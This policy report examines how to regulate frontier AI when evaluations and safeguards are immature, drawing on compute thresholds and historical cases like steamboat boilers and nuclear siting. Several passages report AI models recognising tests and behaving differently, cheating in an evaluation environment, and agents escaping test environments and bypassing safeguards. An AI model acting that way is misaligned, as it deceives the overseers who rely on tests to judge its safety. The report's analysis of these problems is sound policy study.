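# Governing AI Risk Without Mature Technical Tools

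## Which AI rules depend on technical tools?

Many of the rules that governments have written or proposed for the most advanced AI systems depend on knowing how dangerous a model is and whether the protections around it work. Nobody can yet determine either reliably. Some people conclude that such rules won't work as intended until the science improves. Others reply that governments have many powers they can enforce without this knowledge, such as demanding information or limiting chip sales. Each side is right about some rules.

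### Models, compute, tests and safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models, for example Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The range of things these models can do makes them difficult to regulate. An inspector can test a lift against its one job, but a frontier model can write software, summarise a contract and plan an experiment. The UK parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the full potential of the technology is still unclear. Developers increasingly run these models as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own.

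Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It equals the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds of training. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second reach about 10²⁵ FLOP in thirty days. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, above which it presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and puts extra duties on its developer. Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for risk, but it is becoming a less accurate one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to guide, found that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. One of these lets a model use more computing power while it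 works out an answer, which a training total doesn't count.

A model evaluation tests what a model can do or what it tends to do. The two can differ, since a model that can write working attack code may never do so unasked. Demonstrating an ability also doesn't show how reliably the model would succeed, a point that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes about dangerous capabilities in general. A successful test proves that the model has the ability, but a failed test may only mean that the tester wasn't skilled enough to elicit it.

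A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from causing harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. They also filter inputs and outputs, restrict access, and monitor agents so that a person or another program can step in. Evaluations test whether a safeguard works, so when they are weak, no one knows how well the safeguard works.

### How good the tests and safeguards are in late 2026

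Developers now test their models routinely, but the results are hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Models had also become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

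This has got worse since that report came out in February 2026. Anthropic inspects its models' internal states for signs that they treat a situation as a test and act on that belief. It found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, against 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) discusses these figures in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. As the title suggests, the company offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models, which had shown almost no such awareness, came close to American levels within a few months.

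A regulator cannot correct a safety test score by a standard amount, because the evidence conflicts on whether tests make models look safer or less safe than they are. In a LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment that offered an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The result is tentative, since it comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, but it suggests that tests can make a model look safer than it is. At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being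 evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did, and a false purpose shifted results in the opposite direction from the true one.

Giving outsiders more access helps, but it does not always resolve the uncertainty. METR, an independent evaluator, saw extensive non-public data from Anthropic while examining how far AI could speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain.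 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot settle the matter for themselves. Two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions.

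Many safeguards are improving, but risk management remains fallible, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, AAP's release for Bengio and colleagues' report. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. In the headings of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rates catastrophic harm from known misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend) as "likely to be mitigated", but gives unknown, pervasive misalignment a rating of only "somewhat likely". Some safeguards exist but are not switched on. Two researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, complained that this happens often inside the companies, as Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'*. The Commons committee lists recent incidents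 in which agents broke out of test environments and bypassed safeguards.

### The dependency claim

Lawmakers began writing duties around these tools well before the tools were ready. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, documented this in policy texts from three jurisdictions: the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI together with an earlier non-binding "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", and two Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. They sorted the technical requirements into data, compute, models and outputs, compared each with the state of the art, and found that many of the necessary methods were underdeveloped or did not exist. They argued that some duties might therefore be impossible to meet, and that poorly designed ones could burden research and favour large incumbents without making products safe. They called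 for more research on the missing tools and more technical experts in government, and did not oppose regulation itself.

In this report, a rule has a technical dependency if it cannot work without a reliable measurement of a model's behaviour or an effective safeguard.

Their clearest example is Article 55 of the AI Act, which obliges developers of the largest models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". In 2024, many risks had no evaluations, and researchers were unsure whether the existing ones measured the right thing. The shortage has since eased. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and governments run their own tests, although the White House has kept its framework for evaluating frontier AI private, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79*. For the reasons above, it is still uncertain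 what the results mean. The harmonised European standards that would turn the Act's requirements into technical specifications were also still in development at the time of the study in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026).

Rules on large training runs are a second example. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a model crosses the compute threshold, and Biden's order required reports on planned training. Reuel and colleagues accepted that companies could comply but worried about enforcement, because no method existed to verify whether someone was training a large model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the European requirement remains. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still finds policy instruments whose technical feasibility is assumed but not demonstrated.

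Rules on AI-generated content have shifted towards what existing tools can do. Biden's order sought ways to detect synthetic content, but detection without a watermark (a hidden mark that the generator adds) was difficult for text, images and sound. California's AI Transparency Act instead requires developers of generative models to enable watermarking and records of a file's origin (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). Developers can already do this, but the requirement does not address fakes from generators that add no watermark.

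*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) sets out an agenda for the research that Reuel and colleagues called for. That research now also has its own workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, where *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) appeared. In *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, Tiedrich (2026) argues that better tests will lead to faster and more confident policy decisions.

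In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) doubt that testing can deliver this without a scientific breakthrough. They point out that crash tests work because physics lets us predict a car's performance on the road from its performance in the test. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h will also protect them at lower speeds, where the deceleration is smaller. No comparable theory lets us predict a language model's answers elsewhere from its answers on a test. They imagine a regulator checking a talking toy with a short list of requests, in which every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help". The toy could pass by refusing any request containing "help", and later comply when a child says "provide instructions for building a bomb".

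The argument is strong against guarantees but weaker against a regulator who would accept good odds and close monitoring after release. Drug regulators do roughly this, and Stanovsky and colleagues concede that approved drugs still turn out to have unexplained side effects. Their own remedy would require human approval wherever AI serves a high-risk purpose, and an inspector can check for that approval without running any benchmark.

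### What a law can attach to instead

A law can regulate AI without referring to danger. It can apply to a countable input, such as chips or FLOP, or to a company identified by its size or activity (entity-based regulation). It can also forbid a specific act or make someone pay for harm already done. Curl and Rozenshtein list the possible targets, from chip designers, cloud providers and model developers to end users, and distinguish rules that prevent harm from rules that respond to it. They note that nearly every US state prohibits sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent. A prosecutor in such a case needs the image and the person who shared it, but doesn't need test results for the image generator.

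The Commons committee lists ten gaps in British AI law, and only some of them require technical tools to fill. Two are the lack of risk thresholds and the lack of evidence of safety before release, and filling either means measuring what models do. The committee also wants mandatory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and a statutory power to obtain access to models, all of which Parliament could enact without further scientific progress.

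Debates about AI rules often blur two kinds of measurement, and the 2024 survey put both in one catalogue of technical gaps. Measuring a model's behaviour is hard because the model may meet endless situations, testers can sample only a few, and the model may act differently because it is being tested. Counting a company's chips does not change how many it has. The difficulty in checking chips, money or dates is that the company may hide or lie about them. Tax inspectors, auditors and customs officers have long worked against concealment with imperfect results, and governments collect income tax even though they cannot trace every dollar. A secret training run may be very hard to find, but this is a problem of verification, which means checking whether a party keeps a rule without relying only on that party's word. It would remain even if model evaluations were perfect.

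The counterargument also has a weakness, because somebody has to choose the number, the company size or the forbidden act, and a sensible choice reflects a view about risk. Lawmakers form that view once, in advance and for everyone, whereas a test-based rule would require a new one for each model. Whether fixed thresholds are better than case-by-case standards is an old dispute. Deciding in advance also makes the rules rough, and Curl and Rozenshtein warn that a law gets blunter the further upstream it intervenes.

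### Five stages of a rule

The five-stage test helps show where a rule needs a judgement about risk by following the rule from beginning to end. The stages are the trigger (when the rule applies), the duty (what it requires), detection (how anyone finds a breach), judgement (how someone decides on breach and penalty) and release (what ends or loosens the rule, not the release of a model). Two simple rules to test are a ban on releasing a dangerous model and a ban on training with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, an arbitrary figure.

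| Stage | "Do not release a dangerous model" | "Do not train above 10²⁶ FLOP" |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model is dangerous: a judgement about risk | A training run approaches the number: a count |
| Duty | Withhold the model, or add safeguards that work: a judgement about risk | Stop at the number: a count |
| Detection | Anyone can see a public release, but only tests or actual harm reveal the danger | Inspectors look for chips, power use and records: difficult, but no judgement about risk |
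| Judgement | A court decides whether the model was dangerous, and how dangerous | A court compares two numbers, and the fine can grow with the excess |
| Release | Someone shows that the model has become safe: a judgement about risk | On a fixed date, none; "once it is safe", a judgement about risk |

The danger rule requires a judgement about risk at every stage, and with today's evaluations the outcome would mostly depend on who carries the burden of proof. For example, some companies could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. They would be allowed to release those models if the regulator had to prove danger, but not if they had to prove safety themselves. Requiring proof of safety would probably also keep many harmless models from being released.

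The first four stages of the compute cap require only counting compute. The cap will stop some harmless large models and allow some dangerous small ones, and whether anyone could catch a determined evader is a separate question. The last stage is harder because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. A cap that looks strict this year may be lax in three, and whoever revises it needs a reason for the change. A legislature can postpone that decision by writing an expiry date into the law. If the law instead keeps the cap in place until frontier models are safe, someone will have to evaluate those models.

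## How were hazards regulated before they could be measured?

American officials regulated steam boilers, nuclear reactors, toxic air pollutants and food additives before anyone could measure the risks well. They relied instead on an inspector's opinion, an assumed accident, the equipment used in the cleanest factories or a flat ban. These substitutes worked best where engineers understood how a system failed, even if they couldn't say how often it would.

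### Steamboat boilers

High-pressure boilers on American steamboats reportedly killed 273 people between 1825 and 1830, and engineers disagreed about why they burst. Some blamed careless crews, while others thought that water inside the boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then ignited. Between 1831 and 1836, the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, used what historians consider the first federal research grant to test these theories, including by blowing up boilers in a quarry. It disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could explode violently without any sudden rise in pressure. It also sent Congress a draft bill that required, among other things, a minimum thickness of metal and a hydrostatic test, in which an inspector pumps the boiler full of water at well above its working pressure to see whether it holds.

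Congress acted only after more disasters, including one near Cincinnati that killed 151 people in April 1838, and it left out nearly all of the institute's advice. Its *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* (1838) required inspectors to state whether, in their opinion, a boiler was "sound and fit for use", but set no pressure limit and prescribed no test. Owners paid the inspector five dollars a visit and could take the boat to another district if they expected a more lenient inspector there. The act relied mostly on punishment after accidents. A crew member whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour, and in a civil suit an explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner proved otherwise.

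The punishments did little. *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008), a history of American government in the period, describes an 1848 official review that found only eighteen federal prosecutions in ten years. Nine ended in conviction, and the government later remitted all or part of the penalty in six of the nine. The reviewer was also told that the law's severity had driven responsible owners out of the business. One of the act's few specific technical requirements, to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, may have caused explosions. In 1843 Congress was still asking examiners how to test boilers and what pressure limits to set, seven years after the Franklin Institute had proposed an answer.

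In 1852 Congress replaced the inspector's opinion with numerical limits on boiler pressure. Inspectors could allow a new boiler 42 inches across, made of quarter-inch iron plate, a working pressure of at most 110 pounds per square inch, and they tested it at 165. They rated other high-pressure boilers by their strength relative to this one and tested them at one and a half times their working pressure. Manufacturers had to stamp each plate with their name and the quality of the iron. Inspectors now drew a salary, and they issued one-year licenses to engineers and pilots. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* noted that ferries, tugs and steamers under 150 tons were exempt.

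Official statistics recorded 1,571 deaths in the five years before the act and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after it. The true fall was probably smaller, because the earlier count came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Halving the earlier count still leaves a fall of about 60 per cent, even though traffic was growing.

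*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a draft economics paper by Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), used corrected records for the western rivers and divided deaths by the distance people travelled. The figures below are averages of its yearly rates.

| Years | Deaths from boiler explosions per million person-miles |
|---|---|
| 1833–37 | 0.22 |
| 1839–43 | 0.08 |
| 1848–52 | 0.11 |
| 1853–57 | 0.02 |
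| 1858–60 | 0.04 |

Travel had been getting safer since before either law, as builders and crews learned their trade, so on these averages even the 1838 act looks like a success. Once Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend, and for the age and crowding of the boats, the 1838 act had no significant effect, while the 1852 act had a large one. In 1853 the explosion rate was less than a quarter of what the earlier trend predicted, though by 1860 it was back to more than half. The timing leaves some doubt about whether the 1852 act caused the drop, since a pump that kept water flowing to the boilers while a boat was docked had spread just before the act, and a weaker statistical effect also appears if the law is assumed to have begun in 1854 or 1856.

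Langlois and colleagues suspect that federal research did more for safety than federal rules. Mashaw credits the permanent, salaried inspectors. The two explanations are compatible, because the 1852 act gave inspectors a test that drew on the research. They could check whether a boiler held at 165 pounds of pressure without knowing the annual odds of an explosion. By 1852 the essential knowledge was sixteen years old, and France had had more sophisticated rules since 1823, so the main harm from the first law was delay. Better measurement eventually led to detailed engineering standards, but American mechanical engineers did not adopt their first boiler code until 1915.

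### Nuclear reactors

Regulators of early reactors had almost no accidents to study. In 1948 an advisory committee to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, used distance instead. *The Reactor-Site Criteria*, a chapter of Mazuzan and Walker's history of the period, gives the committee's formula for the radius of the controlled area around a reactor:

R = 0.01 × √P

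R is the radius in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A 10-megawatt reactor needed a radius of one mile. A power station generating 1,000 megawatts of electricity, and therefore roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat, needed about seventeen miles. The committee assumed that half of the radioactive fission products would escape from a reactor with no containment building.

A distance of seventeen miles was expensive for utilities, which wanted to build near their customers to save on power lines. Designers began to enclose reactors in airtight steel or concrete, and the AEC accepted this containment as a partial replacement for distance. By 1956 it had approved a site for the Indian Point plant 24 miles from New York City. In 1959 it proposed fixed minimum distances, but withdrew the proposal after the industry objected. Some companies called the wording too vague, and others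 warned that any figures would soon be out of date.

The Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962) said there was "insufficient experience" to write detailed quantitative standards. Applicants had to assume a major accident, generally one in which much of the core melted, and work out how much radiation would leak from the containment. A person standing at the edge of the controlled area for the first two hours should receive no more than 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the whole body, or 300 rem to the thyroid. The same doses, counted over the whole passage of the radioactive cloud, set the outer edge of a thinly populated zone. The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people had to be at least one and a third times as far away as that edge. The Commission stressed that the doses were reference values for comparing sites, not acceptable exposures.

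This method did not require an estimate of how likely a meltdown was, but it depended on a containment that worked. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how reviewers realised in 1966 that the molten core of the newer, much larger reactors might break through the containment. The AEC responded by requiring more backup for the emergency cooling, to prevent the core from melting. It also moved research money from the behaviour of molten cores to tests of the cooling systems. Its argument for safety now depended on the claim that a meltdown was very improbable.

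In the 1950s and 1960s, nobody had a reliable estimate of how likely a major nuclear accident was. A 1957 study, which Congress had requested while writing a law on liability for nuclear accidents, put the worst case at 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) called the probability "exceedingly low" based on a poll of experts. In the mid-1960s, one contractor estimated that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. At that rate, 1,000 reactors could still have two a year. Another estimate ranged from one in a hundred million to one in ten quadrillion. The AEC's staff thought both estimates were useless, and the agency did not publish them.

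The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor. It traced the chains of failures that could lead to an accident, estimated from operating data how often each part failed, and combined the results into an overall probability. The 1974 draft put the chance of a serious accident at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, about sixty times the one in a million that regulators had been assuming. The study also found that most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single faults that disabled several backups at once, and little from the large accident that the rules had focused on.

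Critics attacked the study's calculations, and in early 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over licensing from the AEC, disavowed its summary. Two months later, a small leak and operator error led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to the commission's later account, *The Reactor Safety Study*, the accident restored the earlier study's credibility because it had identified small leaks and operator error as major contributors to risk. The accident also lent some support to the older approach, since the containment largely held.

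The commission began using probabilities but also kept the assumed accident. The 1962 siting test was still in the federal code in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance*. A newer set of reactor rules also keeps the controlled area and the 25-rem figure, according to CustomsMobile's *Population-related considerations*.

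### Toxic air pollutants

The Clean Air Act of 1970 took the opposite approach and required regulators to judge a pollutant's risk before controlling it. Section 112 told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list hazardous air pollutants and then limit each one with "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". For many chemicals that cause cancer, scientists could not identify a dose that was certainly harmless. A literal reading of the law might have required zero emissions and closed whole industries. Listing a pollutant also started a legal deadline for regulating it, so the agency had good reason to list very few.

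By 1990 the EPA had set standards for only seven hazardous air pollutants: asbestos, beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, benzene, arsenic and radionuclides. It had based its vinyl chloride limit on what factories could achieve, but in 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the agency must first decide what level was safe, without considering cost, although "safe" did not have to mean free of all risk.

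Congress abandoned this order of steps in 1990. It listed 189 pollutants in the law itself and told the EPA to issue technology-based standards, which are based on the best existing practice. A new plant must at least match the best-controlled similar plant. Existing plants must at least match the average of the cleanest 12 per cent in their industry, or of the cleanest five if the industry has fewer than thirty plants. The EPA can apply these standards using engineers' measurements of what comes out of the chimneys, without predicting how many people will get cancer.

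Standards based on an industry's best plants may require a plant in a desert to buy the same equipment as one beside a school. They also achieve little if even the best plants are dirty. Congress dealt with part of this by requiring the EPA to assess the remaining danger within eight years of setting each standard, and to tighten the limit if public health requires it. The law still requires a difficult judgement about risk, but companies install controls before the EPA makes it.

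### Cancer-causing food additives

In 1958 Congress began to require proof that a new food additive was safe before anyone could sell it. Representative James Delaney of New York secured a clause under which no additive could count as safe if tests found that it caused cancer in people or animals. The clause made no allowance for dose. Nobody could then estimate how much cancer a tiny amount would cause, so a positive result in animals took the place of that estimate.

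The ban expanded even though its wording stayed the same. Further animal studies identified more carcinogens, and chemists went from measuring residues in parts per million to measuring them in parts per billion. Traces too small to detect in 1958 could now make a food illegal. In 1962, Congress added an exception with the same weakness. It allowed cancer-causing drugs in livestock feed as long as approved tests found no residue in the meat, so its strictness depended on how sensitive the tests were.

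In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, because high doses had caused bladder tumours in rats. Dieters and diabetics protested, and within months Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000, after researchers concluded that the rats' tumours arose in a way that did not apply to people.

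The fight over pesticides lasted longer. A National Research Council committee warned in 1987 that the clause could keep a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk off the market while older and more dangerous ones stayed in use. The EPA tried to disregard trivial risks, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the clause did not allow this. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and instead required "a reasonable certainty" of no harm. The original ban still applies to additives, and a matching clause from 1960 applies to colourings. In January 2025 the FDA revoked its approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food because it caused tumours in rats, though the agency stated that the mechanism does not occur in humans.

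A law that banned any AI model with a demonstrated dangerous capability could expand in the same way. As testers got better at eliciting capabilities, more models would fail, including some that millions of people already used without harm. To prevent this, a legislature would have to specify in advance how much of the capability matters, and the Delaney clause was written to avoid making that kind of estimate.

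### How far the comparison with AI goes

Steamboat boiler explosions gave regulators plenty of evidence. Figures from Langlois and colleagues imply about sixteen explosions on the western rivers in 1850, all public and easy to attribute. Even so, no one separated the effect of the 1852 act from the general improvement in safety until 1994. A catastrophe caused by AI might not follow a series of accidents like this. Biologists faced a similar situation in 1974, when they paused some gene-splicing experiments without any accidents to learn from.

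Averages are also a poor guide when one event can outweigh all the others. According to Design World, the steamboat *Sultana* was overloaded and had too little water in its boilers when it exploded in 1865. The explosion killed more than 1,000 people, over three times the official total for the first five years of the 1852 act. Anyone judging the act on its record up to 1857 would have had no warning of such a disaster. Likewise, a few years without a serious AI accident would give no warning of a later one.

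Records of small failures could still warn regulators in time if AI disasters grow out of such failures. Three Mile Island grew out of small faults of a kind that analysts could find in ordinary operating records, and AI agents already fail in small ways, as the British committee's list of escapes from test environments shows. But this works only if dangerous systems misbehave in minor ways first. A model that behaved well until it had a real opportunity to do harm would leave nothing in the records. A model may also act differently once a test is over, as the evidence on test awareness suggests, whereas a boiler that holds at 165 pounds in the test will hold at 110 on the river the next day.

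Reactor regulators did not know the probability of a meltdown, but they knew roughly how much radioactive material a core contained, and so how much could escape. They also knew that distance would dilute it. Nobody has a comparable upper limit for the harm a frontier model could do, and distance offers little protection from software that anyone can copy. The events of 1966 are a closer parallel to AI. Containment had seemed sufficient for small reactors, and the problem appeared only when reactors grew. Safeguards that work for this year's models may also fail as models grow.

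The comparison with AI is weakest where a rule needs a control that works. Hydrostatic tests found weak boilers, and factory filters removed pollutants. A government could write a technology-based standard for AI by requiring every frontier developer to match the safeguards of the most careful few, and enough companies now publish their safety practices to make this feasible. The standard would probably improve safeguards at the least careful companies. But engineers can measure how much a filter removes, while nobody can yet similarly measure how well refusal training or agent monitoring works, so the standard might spread a practice that does not work. It could also discourage the leading companies from adding expensive safeguards that would then become compulsory for them.

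The four cases may also be unrepresentative. All are American, and all four hazards were eventually measured, which is partly why historians can describe them so well. The cases show that governments can enforce rules without a good estimate of risk, but they are much less informative about hazards for which the estimate never comes or comes too late.

Some of the 1852 steamboat reforms required no knowledge of boilers. Congress paid the inspectors a salary, so they no longer depended on fees from the owners they inspected. It barred an inspector from licensing an engineer whom another district had rejected as unfit. It also let inspectors summon witnesses and question them under oath. Legislators could give AI inspectors similar independence and powers, so they would not need a company's permission to investigate or publish.

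## When risk cannot be measured, should rules use fixed thresholds?

In 1838, Congress required steamboat boilers to be "sound and fit for use." Legal economists would call this a standard, because someone had to decide case by case what it meant. In 1852, Congress limited boiler pressure to 110 pounds per square inch. They would call this a bright-line rule, because the limit was set in advance and an inspector could apply it by reading a gauge. The most common bright line in AI law is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin.

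Officials can apply a compute threshold without testing any model, but it covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. It can still be a good choice when tests are poor and missing a danger would be very harmful. However, officials have to adjust the threshold as the technology changes, and choosing a new one usually takes some knowledge of what models can do.

### What rules and standards cost

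Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) treated the precision of a law as a choice whose costs and benefits lawmakers should weigh. Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) built on that work and listed four things that change with precision: how many people comply, how often the law gives the wrong result, what it costs to write and what it costs to apply. A precise rule is usually expensive to write because lawmakers must study its effects and agree on a figure, but it is cheap to apply because people can predict the outcome and have less to argue about.

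*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards. A legislature does this work once for a rule, but under a standard every company's lawyers have to guess what the law requires, and a court has to decide in each dispute. Kaplow also points out that rules can be complex, so when a simple rule gives wrong results, the problem may be its simplicity rather than the decision to fix it in advance.

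Rules save the most money where many similar cases arise. Only a few companies train frontier AI models, though, and each model matters a great deal, so the usual economics would favour a standard. But a standard only postpones the question of how dangerous a model is. The judge or regulator who eventually has to answer it needs the same evaluations that the legislature lacked. Waiting helps if the science improves in the meantime, or if an accident supplies evidence. But as the legal scholar Howard Latin points out, lawmakers and judges, unlike scientists, can't suspend judgement until then, because making no decision favours whoever benefits from the status quo. They often fall back on crude rules that they can at least administer.

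Diver's main example is the American rule that made airline pilots retire at 60. The Federal Aviation Administration adopted it in 1959, while conceding that its data did not identify a particular age at which pilots became a hazard. It could have banned pilots who posed "an unreasonable risk", but people would have disagreed about who did, and many pilots would have demanded a hearing. A more complex rule could have combined age with blood pressure, eyesight and experience, but nobody knew how to weigh them. Congress later ordered a study of the rule's medical basis. The study panel reviewed many medical and simulator tests, found none that predicted a pilot's decline well enough to replace age, and recommended keeping the rule. Diver agreed, but thought the case was close because 500 to 1,000 pilots a year were reaching 60 and each replacement cost about $250,000 to train. Congress raised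 the age to 65 in 2007, after the international limit had risen, but there was still no individual test that could replace an age limit.

Bank licensing shows what can happen under a broad standard when officials struggle to predict the risk. Before 1976, the office that charters American national banks published only five broad factors, such as a bank's earning prospects and the needs of its community. The office approved 18 per cent of applications in 1967 and 66 per cent in 1973. Economic conditions had changed, but a Senate committee later found that the office's own reviewers often disagreed with one another and that some of their forecasts were far off. Diver defended the vague criteria by arguing that a bank's chance of failure depends on too many local conditions for a formula to capture. That defence is weaker if the officials couldn't predict those conditions either.

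Standards also let large companies influence what regulators require. A regulator who waits before setting a requirement can learn from what companies do in the meantime. But *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) showed that companies that are large relative to the market will act strategically to influence the result. A frontier developer might, for example, put off a safeguard to make it look impractical. Companies can't influence a fixed rule in this way, although they can lobby before lawmakers fix it.

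### An example with numbers

Suppose developers plan 100 training runs, 10 of which would produce a dangerous model. A fixed compute threshold misses 1 dangerous run and blocks 31 safe ones. A regulator who instead examines each run with a weak test misses 4 dangerous runs and blocks 9 safe ones. Lawyers call missing dangerous runs under-inclusion and blocking safe ones over-inclusion.

Let M be the cost of missing a dangerous run and B the cost of wrongly blocking a safe one. The line is better when

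M + 31B < 4M + 9B

This simplifies to 22B < 3M, so the line is better when a missed danger is more than about 7.3 times as bad as a wrongly blocked safe run. Someone who puts the ratio at fifty should choose the line, and someone who puts it at five should choose the test. They disagree about how bad the harm would be, and counting compute can't settle that judgement about risk.

The cost of testing also affects the break-even ratio. If examining a run costs a tenth as much as wrongly blocking one, a hundred examinations add 10B to the cost of the test, and the ratio falls from 7.3 to 4.

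The share of runs that are dangerous matters even more. If only 1 run in 100 is dangerous and both methods keep the same error rates, missing a dangerous run has to do about 81 times as much harm as blocking a safe one before the fixed threshold is better. Nobody knows these figures for real models, because measuring them would require knowing which runs were dangerous. A legislature that sets a threshold is therefore guessing at its error rates as well as the severity of the harm.

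If an AI catastrophe would be so harmful that the exact figures don't matter, as some people would argue, that supports a ban on all such training more than it supports a threshold. With the original numbers, blocking all 100 runs is better than using the line once a missed danger is more than 59 times as bad as a blocked safe run.

Most existing thresholds trigger duties, such as notifying a regulator, rather than block models. These duties cost a company far less than abandoning a model, so lawmakers can accept a threshold that catches many more harmless models than they could if it triggered a ban. But the duties also prevent less harm than a ban would.

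### Why lawmakers chose compute

In 2023, Toner and Fist, researchers at two Washington think tanks, summarised a series of workshops on how to define frontier AI in law. They gave several reasons for using training compute. Among models of the same type, those trained with more compute are generally more capable. Compute is also fairly easy to define, measure and verify. Because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, a high threshold would automatically exempt small developers.

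Another reason is that a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but nobody can test the model until it exists. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes how this made regulation easier. Researchers had found that a model's error in predicting text falls in a regular way as compute and data increase, so a regulator could use those inputs to estimate roughly what a new model would be able to do. The estimate was rough because practical abilities are only loosely related to prediction error, and some appear without warning.

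The EU uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, while American lawmakers have mostly used 10²⁶. The higher threshold appeared in President Biden's revoked order, in a 2025 export framework that covered the weights of trained models, and in California's 2025 frontier AI law. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than thirty models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but only a few above 10²⁶. Both counts have certainly grown since. These counts are partly guesswork because developers often keep their compute figures private.

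### How to count it

Instead of multiplying chips, speed and time, a developer can estimate compute from the design of the model. For language models, the usual approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. During training, each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and four more to work out how the parameters should change. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP), roughly a third of the European threshold.

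Adding up a project's compute is easy compared with deciding what to include. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that developers should count everything a project used, including the compute spent on generating training data and on versions they later abandoned. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had recommended leaving out discarded versions and repeated calculations. Casper and colleagues object that this would let developers move much of their work into exempt categories. Their own approach also leaves some cases unclear, because a company's basic research may contribute to several models.

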